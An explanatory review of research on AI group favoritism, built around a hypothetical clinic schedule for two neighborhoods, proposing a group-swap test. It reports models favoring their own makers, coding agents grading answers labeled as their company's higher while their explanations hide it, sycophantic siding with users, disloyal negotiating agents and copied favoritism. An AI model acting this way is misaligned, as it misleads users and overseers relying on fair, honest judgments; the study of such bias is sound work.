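People make group demands in ordinary conversations with chatbots as well as in public consultations. A Hill resident might ask a chatbot for a speech about why Hill deserves more appointments, or tell the clinic's own system to move Hill's patients up the queue. Researchers have measured several behaviors relevant to these requests, usually by changing a name, a label or a pronoun and checking whether the answer changes. A few studies test what a model does when someone asks it to take a side, while most of the others found favoritism that nobody had asked for.

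### Four kinds of request

Requests on behalf of a group differ in what a fair answer would look like:

| Request | Clinic example | An even-handed response |
|---|---|---|
| Argue my group's case | "Write a speech on why Hill needs more appointments" | An equally strong speech for Valley when a Valley resident asks |
| Advise me on my group's interests | "Which candidate for mayor would be better for Hill?" | The same facts for everyone, applied to the interests of the person asking |
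| Divide something between groups | "Draw up next week's schedule and put Hill first" | The same schedule whoever asks, based on what patients need |
| Write a rule for everyone | "I live in Hill. Write the town's rule for ranking patients" | The same rule whoever asks, with reasons that both neighborhoods can examine |

A speech may be one-sided because everyone knows it is a speech and the other side can write its own, but a schedule can't be, because all the patients share it. A single refusal rate would hide this difference. Suppose researchers send a model 25 requests of each kind. A model that helps with every speech and piece of advice but refuses to draw up biased schedules or rules would refuse half of them. A model that refuses the speeches and advice but puts Hill first in every schedule and rule would have the same refusal rate, even though it handles almost every request wrongly.

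*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) separates requests in a similar way. In its test, a model must first pick a side on a disputed question. It must then argue for one side, help with a decision that belongs to someone else, and advise a user who faces the decision personally. In the last two cases the user also mentions leaning one way, so the test can compare how far an answer follows the user's opinion with how far it follows the model's own. Advice that follows the model's opinion can take the decision away from the user, while advice that merely follows the user's leaning can make her more confident without giving her anything new to consider.

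### Arguing a group's case

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models the same writing task for both subjects in each of 50 pairs from opposite sides of US politics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. When they asked it to criticize Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" on any religion and offered a critique of particular doctrines and movements instead. Either answer might be defensible alone, but the model would have treated a Muslim and a Christian differently if each had asked for a polemic against the other's religion.

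The researchers scored how helpful the answers were and whether the framing was equally favorable across a pair, for example whether both answers contained similar caveats. They also ran an existing test of whether a model helps both sides or declines both.

| Model | Balanced framing | Helpfulness | Treats both sides' requests alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
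| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

The helpfulness score averages all the answers, so it can't show favoritism by itself. A model would score 50 percent whether it gave full help to one side and none to the other or gave both sides half the help they asked for. The last column is closer to a test that swaps the groups, and it shows that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually treat opposing requests alike. The low framing scores suggest that even when these models help both sides, the two essays often differ in tone and in the number of qualifications.

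The last row shows that developers can reduce the problem. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts with separate rewards for balanced framing and for helpfulness. They argue that both rewards were needed because a model rewarded only for balance learns to hedge everything, while one rewarded only for helpfulness learns to adopt whatever slant the user wants. Adding Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to the prompts of its Claude models was simpler but less effective, since it reduced their helpfulness by about as much as it improved their balance.

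Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tested 11 models in 16 languages. They asked each model for passages for and against positions on 14 political topics, then had another model judge 12,318 pairs. The judge found that 14.5 percent of the pairs helped one side more. On gender, immigration and climate change, only 60 to 75 percent of pairs treated the two sides evenly, and all 11 models leaned the same way, so a user can't avoid the lean by switching among them. The overall rate is less certain, because three judges rated between 85.9 and 97.2 percent of the same pairs as even, though they agreed on which topics were least even.

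These results concern essays. An agent that negotiates for someone has a harder job because it must also respond to the other side. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, built 75 test conversations in which an agent represents one person while a counterparty presses it for information or concessions. The 13 models they tested differed sharply in how loyal they stayed to the person they represented. If Hill and Valley each sent an agent to negotiate over a shared budget, the neighborhood with the less loyal model would be at a disadvantage even if both had given the same instructions.

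### Advice that leans without being asked

Users usually want advice that fits their interests, but they also need accurate facts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT's election answers depend on who is asking. The study recruited 160 users in five US states in the last days before the 2026 midterms. Each user's own account sent the same questions four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which did not know the memory setting, then rated each answer from −3 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans).

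With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. An answer with memory and one without also differed in slant by about 0.1 points more than two answers without memory differed from each other. The slant came from what the answers emphasized. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice.

This effect is small and comes from a preliminary analysis, and nobody in the study asked for it. Some of it may be appropriate. If a user has told ChatGPT that she works in a car factory, an answer about tariffs should probably say more about cars. But if two neighbors ask the same factual question and each gets an answer that favors their own side, they will find it harder to agree on what the candidates have promised.

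Advice can also favor the company that built the model. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) used 25 prompts to have 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They measured whether each company's models judged their own maker less harshly than the others. On their scale, 0 means no difference and 1 means a model always excuses its own company and always condemns the rest. Models from xAI had the highest score, at 0.15. The researchers also found strong evidence of favoritism in models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, but none in those from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

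Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a different pattern when models made forecasts. In their prompts, a user asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst and mentions a possible investment in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The two studies don't contradict each other about OpenAI, because excusing a scandal and making a forecast are different tasks. Together, they show that a developer can't conclude that a model is free of favoritism from one kind of question.

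In another experiment, Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labeled as coming from different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher grades to answers labeled as Claude's than to those labeled as GPT's. OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two datasets. When the researchers added an instruction to grade fairly, Anthropic's agent stopped favoring answers labeled as its own company's, but OpenAI's agent did not. The agents mostly gave no sign that they had used the labels, so a user who read their explanations would not have noticed the bias.

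A short instruction about a model's identity can change which AI system it favors. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match the names of two AI systems with pleasant and unpleasant words. On its public website, GPT-4o favored its own name over Gemini's in 98 percent of its choices. Through the developer interface, where nothing in the prompt identified it, the figure was 53 percent, close to chance. The figure rose to 94 percent when the researchers added a line telling the model it was ChatGPT, and fell below 1 percent when they told it that it was Gemini. Telling the models to be neutral did not remove the effect.

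GPT-4o is now an old model, and matching words is very different from treating patients. Still, a town that introduces its system as "Hill's health assistant" might get a different queue from one that doesn't, and it could easily check by running the system with and without that introduction.

### Dividing things between groups

Early studies found that language models readily favor one group over another. In 2024, for example, Hu and colleagues reported that many models completed sentences beginning "We are" more positively than sentences beginning "They are". In later experiments, AI agents sorted into arbitrary groups favored their own group when dividing points. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, points out that the agents in these experiments gave up nothing by favoring their group, and tests whether they still do it when they have to give something up.

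Chen puts eight agents into two groups with meaningless names, such as Blue and Gold. In the first version of the task, an agent splits ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and keeps none. In the second, it can also keep points for itself. Chen measures favoritism as the gap between the points given to the agent's own group and those given to the other group. For GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, the group label alone produced a gap of 6.2 points in the first version but only 1.8 in the second. Across the twelve OpenAI models with a large gap in the first version, the typical gap fell from about 6 points to about 2.

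When giving left an agent with less, its choices depended more on what it had seen than on the group label. After ten rounds of play, the record of who gave what to whom raised favoritism by 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. When Chen replaced the real record with an invented one in which everyone shared equally, favoritism almost disappeared. When the invented record showed the agent's own group favoring the other group, all 15 models did the same. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to the behavior they had observed and had no fixed loyalty to their group.

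A clinic system that assigns appointments keeps none for itself, so its position is closer to the costless task, where labels had the larger effect. However, Chen's agents belonged to one of the groups, and the clinic system does not. The newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed no label effect in the costless task because they split the points evenly.

Reading a record of favoritism could make the models share less evenly. GPT-6 Astra shared equally in 590 of 592 replies during ordinary play, but after reading an invented record in which each group favored itself, it gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved much the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly didn't copy the favoritism, with a gap of only 0.8 points, but it did copy generosity toward the other group. A clinic system that can read years of schedules favoring Hill might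 therefore continue the practice without being asked, even if it passed a fairness test that didn't include those schedules.

The agents' explanations can change along with their choices. In one example from *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), an agent divides points equally between two members of the same group and explains that this is fair. When the same agent chooses between a member of its own group and a member of the other group, it gives its own group's member 19 points, takes 14 from the other member, and explains that it wants to support its own group.

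#### Putting a price on lives

Other researchers look for favoritism by asking models to choose between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) presents a model with many pairs, such as saving a number of lives in one country or a different number in another, and fits a curve to its choices:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $U_X(N)$ is the value the model's choices imply for $N$ lives in country $X$. Setting two countries' values equal gives an exchange rate. If both have $a = 1$ and their $b$ values differ by 0.7, one life in the favored country counts for about two in the other. By this method, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than those in China, and lives in China less than those in Pakistan, though it may deny any such preference when asked directly.

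Phan and colleagues applied the method to race with Qwen3-14B. Before its extra training, the model valued the lives of every non-white group well below those of white people, the opposite of the bias many readers might expect from the GPT-4o result. Afterward the values were much closer to equal, even though the training had dealt only with politics.

These exchange rates are good evidence that some models had learned unequal associations, but weak evidence about how those models would have scheduled patients. When two countries have different values of $a$, the exchange rate depends on how many lives are at stake, so a ratio for ten lives need not hold for a thousand. Phan and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that models' answers to political questionnaires change a good deal when someone paraphrases the questions, and forced choices about lives could well have the same weakness.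 The questions are also hypothetical, and Chen's results show how much a group label can matter when a choice has no consequences for the model.

Unequal values sometimes have explanations other than favoritism. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) asks how much compensation people in different countries should receive for a one-hour delay. The amounts vary by country, but so do wages and living costs, and the paper takes no position on whether equal or unequal amounts would be fairer. In a test that changed only the country's name, this variation would count as bias. Stating each traveler's wage, and swapping the wages as well as the countries, could separate the effect of income from that of nationality.

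#### Assistants with several users

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models as assistants shared by people who want different things. In one task, a chief executive tells the assistant to halt a project while an engineer tells it to continue, and the assistant has to choose which instructions to follow. The best models usually chose correctly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 96.9, on a measure that penalizes both following the wrong instructions and ignoring the right ones. But these models were less reliable at carrying out instructions when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol did so correctly 94.2 percent of the time when users agreed and 86.8 percent when they didn't.

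The right answers in this task follow rank and the organization's overall goals. That suits a company, but Ana and Ben have equal standing at a public clinic, and an assistant that defers well to a boss may still choose badly between equals. The scheduling task is closer to their situation because it gives every required participant equal weight. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid meeting time in only 80.1 percent of cases. The task still differs from the clinic's problem, because a valid meeting time suits everyone and the clinic has too few appointments to do that. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to future work.

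### When the user is a party to the dispute

The closest existing experiment to swapping the two sides' roles uses individuals instead of groups. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 disputes over matters like an overhanging tree or a shared kitchen, with one paragraph from each side. The model always saw both paragraphs, but the same paragraph was labeled "my side" in one version and "their side" in another. They also reversed the order of the paragraphs, and asked the model whom it would side with.

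Both models tested tended to side with the user, even though she had only said which side was hers and hadn't asked them to favor it. Calling a paragraph "my side" shifted GPT-4.1 toward the user by an average of 9.3 in log-odds and the small model Qwen2.5-7B by 16.1. On this scale, going from a 1 percent to a 99 percent chance of siding with someone is a change of about 9.2. Qwen favored the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 favored the other party in a minority of them.

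Telling GPT-4.1 not to be biased in the user's favor worked poorly, because it became biased against the user instead. It worked better to give the model the verdict of a copy of itself that had read the same dispute with the parties called "Person D" and "Person Q". Both models usually accepted the copy's verdict, though somewhat more often when it favored the user.

Christian and Mazor also had the models make yes-or-no decisions about loans, promotions and similar matters for people of different races and genders. Asking the models to imagine that they didn't know a person's race or gender, a verbal version of the veil of ignorance, made their answers less like the ones they gave when that information was withheld. For GPT-4.1, the average error more than doubled, from 3.9 to 9.2 on the same scale. A clinic that wants its system to ignore where patients live should delete the addresses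 before the system reads the file, because telling it to disregard them may increase the error.

These two models are well behind current ones, so their results may not carry over. Newer work uses similar designs. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) takes online posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, rewrites each as a story about "Person A", and compares the model's verdicts on the two versions. The comparison counts a difference only if the judgment of the act itself changes, which has the advantage of ignoring any sympathy the model offers when it addresses the user directly.

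Group bias can also work against the user. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) changes the genders of the people in such disputes. In all four models tested, the verdicts that changed usually shifted in a woman's favor. This pattern was stronger when the woman was the other party than when she was the user. A man who describes a quarrel with a woman may therefore get a harsher verdict than he would for the same quarrel with a man, even if the model generally tends to please its users.

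### Judging by a general rule

None of these experiments tests whether a rule that a model writes for everyone depends on who asked for it. Two other experiments come close by testing whether models apply moral standards consistently.

Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, ran 12,000 conversations with two small models. In each, a user from one of 20 professions discussed work in neutral terms, then asked how wrong an act was from 0 to 100, without expressing a moral opinion. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law still varied by 36 points between professions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's by 22. GPT-4.1 mini rated cheating most harshly for users who supervised casino tables. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated killing near 100 for every profession.

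Jumping a medical queue is more like cheating than killing, so such models could give a judge and a community organizer different answers about it. The study had no condition without a profession, because the models tended to guess one anyway. It can therefore show that the answers differ, but not which one is unbiased.

Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, started with 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard". They varied the subject, using words such as "you", "she" and "they", to produce 14,850 sentences, and asked nine models whether each was fair. The models were more likely to call sentences fair if they were in the third person and less likely if they were addressed to "you". They called sentences about non-binary people fair most often and sentences about men fair least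 often. The most accurate model, Grok 4 Fast, showed its strongest biases in each direction when it was 19.6 percent more likely to call third-person sentences about one non-binary person fair, and 22.9 percent more likely to call sentences addressed to a group of men unfair.

This is almost a small role swap, because the person changes while the reason stays the same. It gives no sign that models favor whoever says "I". But its sentences are claims about what someone deserves, and none of them weighs one group's claim against another's.

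### A direct test with the groups exchanged

None of these studies tests how a model responds when a user demands that one group come first in dividing scarce goods. The studies of political essays test user requests, but an essay for one side takes nothing from the other, and the allocation studies involve scarce goods but no such demand. No study here makes the same demand with the groups swapped, with and without a reason, and compares how far the model complies.

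Such a test would be easy to build from the clinic case. The researchers would write a description of the town, its patients and their pain, and ask the model to draw up a schedule that puts one neighborhood first. They would vary which neighborhood the demand favors and where the user lives. Let $C_{gu}$ be the average compliance with demands favoring group $g$ from users in group $u$, where 0 means the model ignores the demand and 100 means it follows it completely. With $H$ for Hill and $V$ for Valley, two differences are of interest:

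$$\text{Group gap} = \frac{C_{HH} + C_{HV}}{2} - \frac{C_{VV} + C_{VH}}{2}$$

$$\text{User gap} = \frac{C_{HH} + C_{VV}}{2} - \frac{C_{HV} + C_{VH}}{2}$$

The group gap shows whether the model prefers Hill, and the user gap shows whether it prefers the asker's own group. Suppose compliance is 80 when Hill's residents ask for Hill, 60 when Valley's residents ask for Valley, 50 when Valley's residents ask for Hill, and 30 when Hill's residents ask for Valley. The group gap is 20 points and the user gap is 30. A simpler study that only let people ask for their own neighborhood would find the difference between 80 and 60 but miss the larger user gap.

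The researchers would then write three versions of every request. One would give no reason, another would say that the neighborhood lost its clinic to pay for the other neighborhood's, and a third would give an irrelevant reason, such as altitude. When the groups are swapped, the supporting facts have to be swapped too, so if Hill says it lost its clinic, the town records need to show that Hill's clinic closed. Otherwise a model that checks the records would rightly reject Hill's claim, and the test would count the rejection as bias.

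Earlier findings suggest several precautions:

- **Many wordings.** Amayuelas and colleagues found that 88 percent of the variation in how their models positioned neutral passages came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language. One phrasing for each group could produce a gap by accident.
- **Several languages.** In the same study, the language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the remaining variation as the choice of model did. Neighborhoods whose residents speak different languages might get different treatment for that reason alone.
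- **A record of past decisions.** Chen's results suggest running the test both in an empty conversation and after the model has read schedules that favored one side.
- **Hidden names.** The people or models that score the answers should see "Group A" and "Group B", so that their own sympathies don't affect the scores.
- **Real and invented groups.** A model has no prior associations with Hill and Valley, so a second version should use nationalities, religions or parties. Real groups have different histories, so the prompt has to state all the facts that matter.

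The test would also need to be large. If a model complies about half the time, detecting a 5-percentage-point gap between groups with the usual statistical standards takes roughly 1,600 answers per group, which current models can produce cheaply.

### What the results would mean

Suppose the researchers get one of these sets of results for the scheduling request, where each figure is the percentage of demands that the model follows:

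| Hill, no reason | Valley, no reason | Hill, lost its clinic | Valley, lost its clinic | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | It does what the user says |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | It rejects any demand that names a group |
| 10 | 10 | 70 | 70 | It responds to the reason and treats both groups alike |
| 60 | 20 | 80 | 40 | It prefers Hill |
| 10 | 10 | 75 | 30 | It believes Hill's reasons more readily than Valley's |

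The first three models have no group gap, yet they would run a clinic very differently. The model that rejects every named group would make the same mistake as a crude ban on names, turning away Valley's well-founded claim along with Hill's unsupported demand. The model that responds to reasons comes closest to applying a fair discount, provided it ignores the altitude argument. If altitude raised its compliance as much as the closure did, the model would be responding to any reason, good or bad, and articulate residents could get their way by offering any argument at all.

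The last model in the table treats groups equally until they give reasons for their requests, and then it holds one side's reasons to a higher standard. Young's criticism of impartial standards predicts this sort of bias. A study that left out reasons would miss it, so the version with stated reasons is probably the most informative part of the test.

The same figures would mean something different for other requests. If all the demands were for speeches, 95 percent for every neighborhood would be an excellent result, because each would get an advocate. For advice, the researchers should check whether Hill's and Valley's residents received the same facts, rather than measuring compliance. For rules, they could remove the users' names and compare the texts. If Hill's residents get "first come, first served" more often and Valley's get "most pain first", the model is writing rules to suit its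 users, even though each rule would pass a role swap.

When a model has to divide something between groups, equal compliance with their requests is poor evidence that it is impartial. Suppose the clinic has ten appointments a week and 20 patients, ten from each neighborhood. Ten patients are in severe pain, two from Hill and eight from Valley. A model that always obeys gives all ten appointments to Hill when a Hill resident asks and all ten to Valley when a Valley resident asks. It complies with 100 percent of requests from both neighborhoods, but the clinic treats two of the severe cases when Hill asks and eight when Valley asks. If the neighborhoods take turns asking, on average half of the patients in severe pain go without an appointment.

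An impartial model would treat all ten severe cases every week, whoever asked. Valley would get eight appointments and Hill two, so the model would seem to favor Valley if researchers looked only at how much of its request each neighborhood got. To check for favoritism, they have to swap the patients' illnesses along with the neighborhoods' names. Hill should then get eight appointments and Valley two. If Valley still gets more, the model is responding to the name. The test should therefore score the finished schedule against the patients' needs and separately report how often the model agrees to each group's requests.
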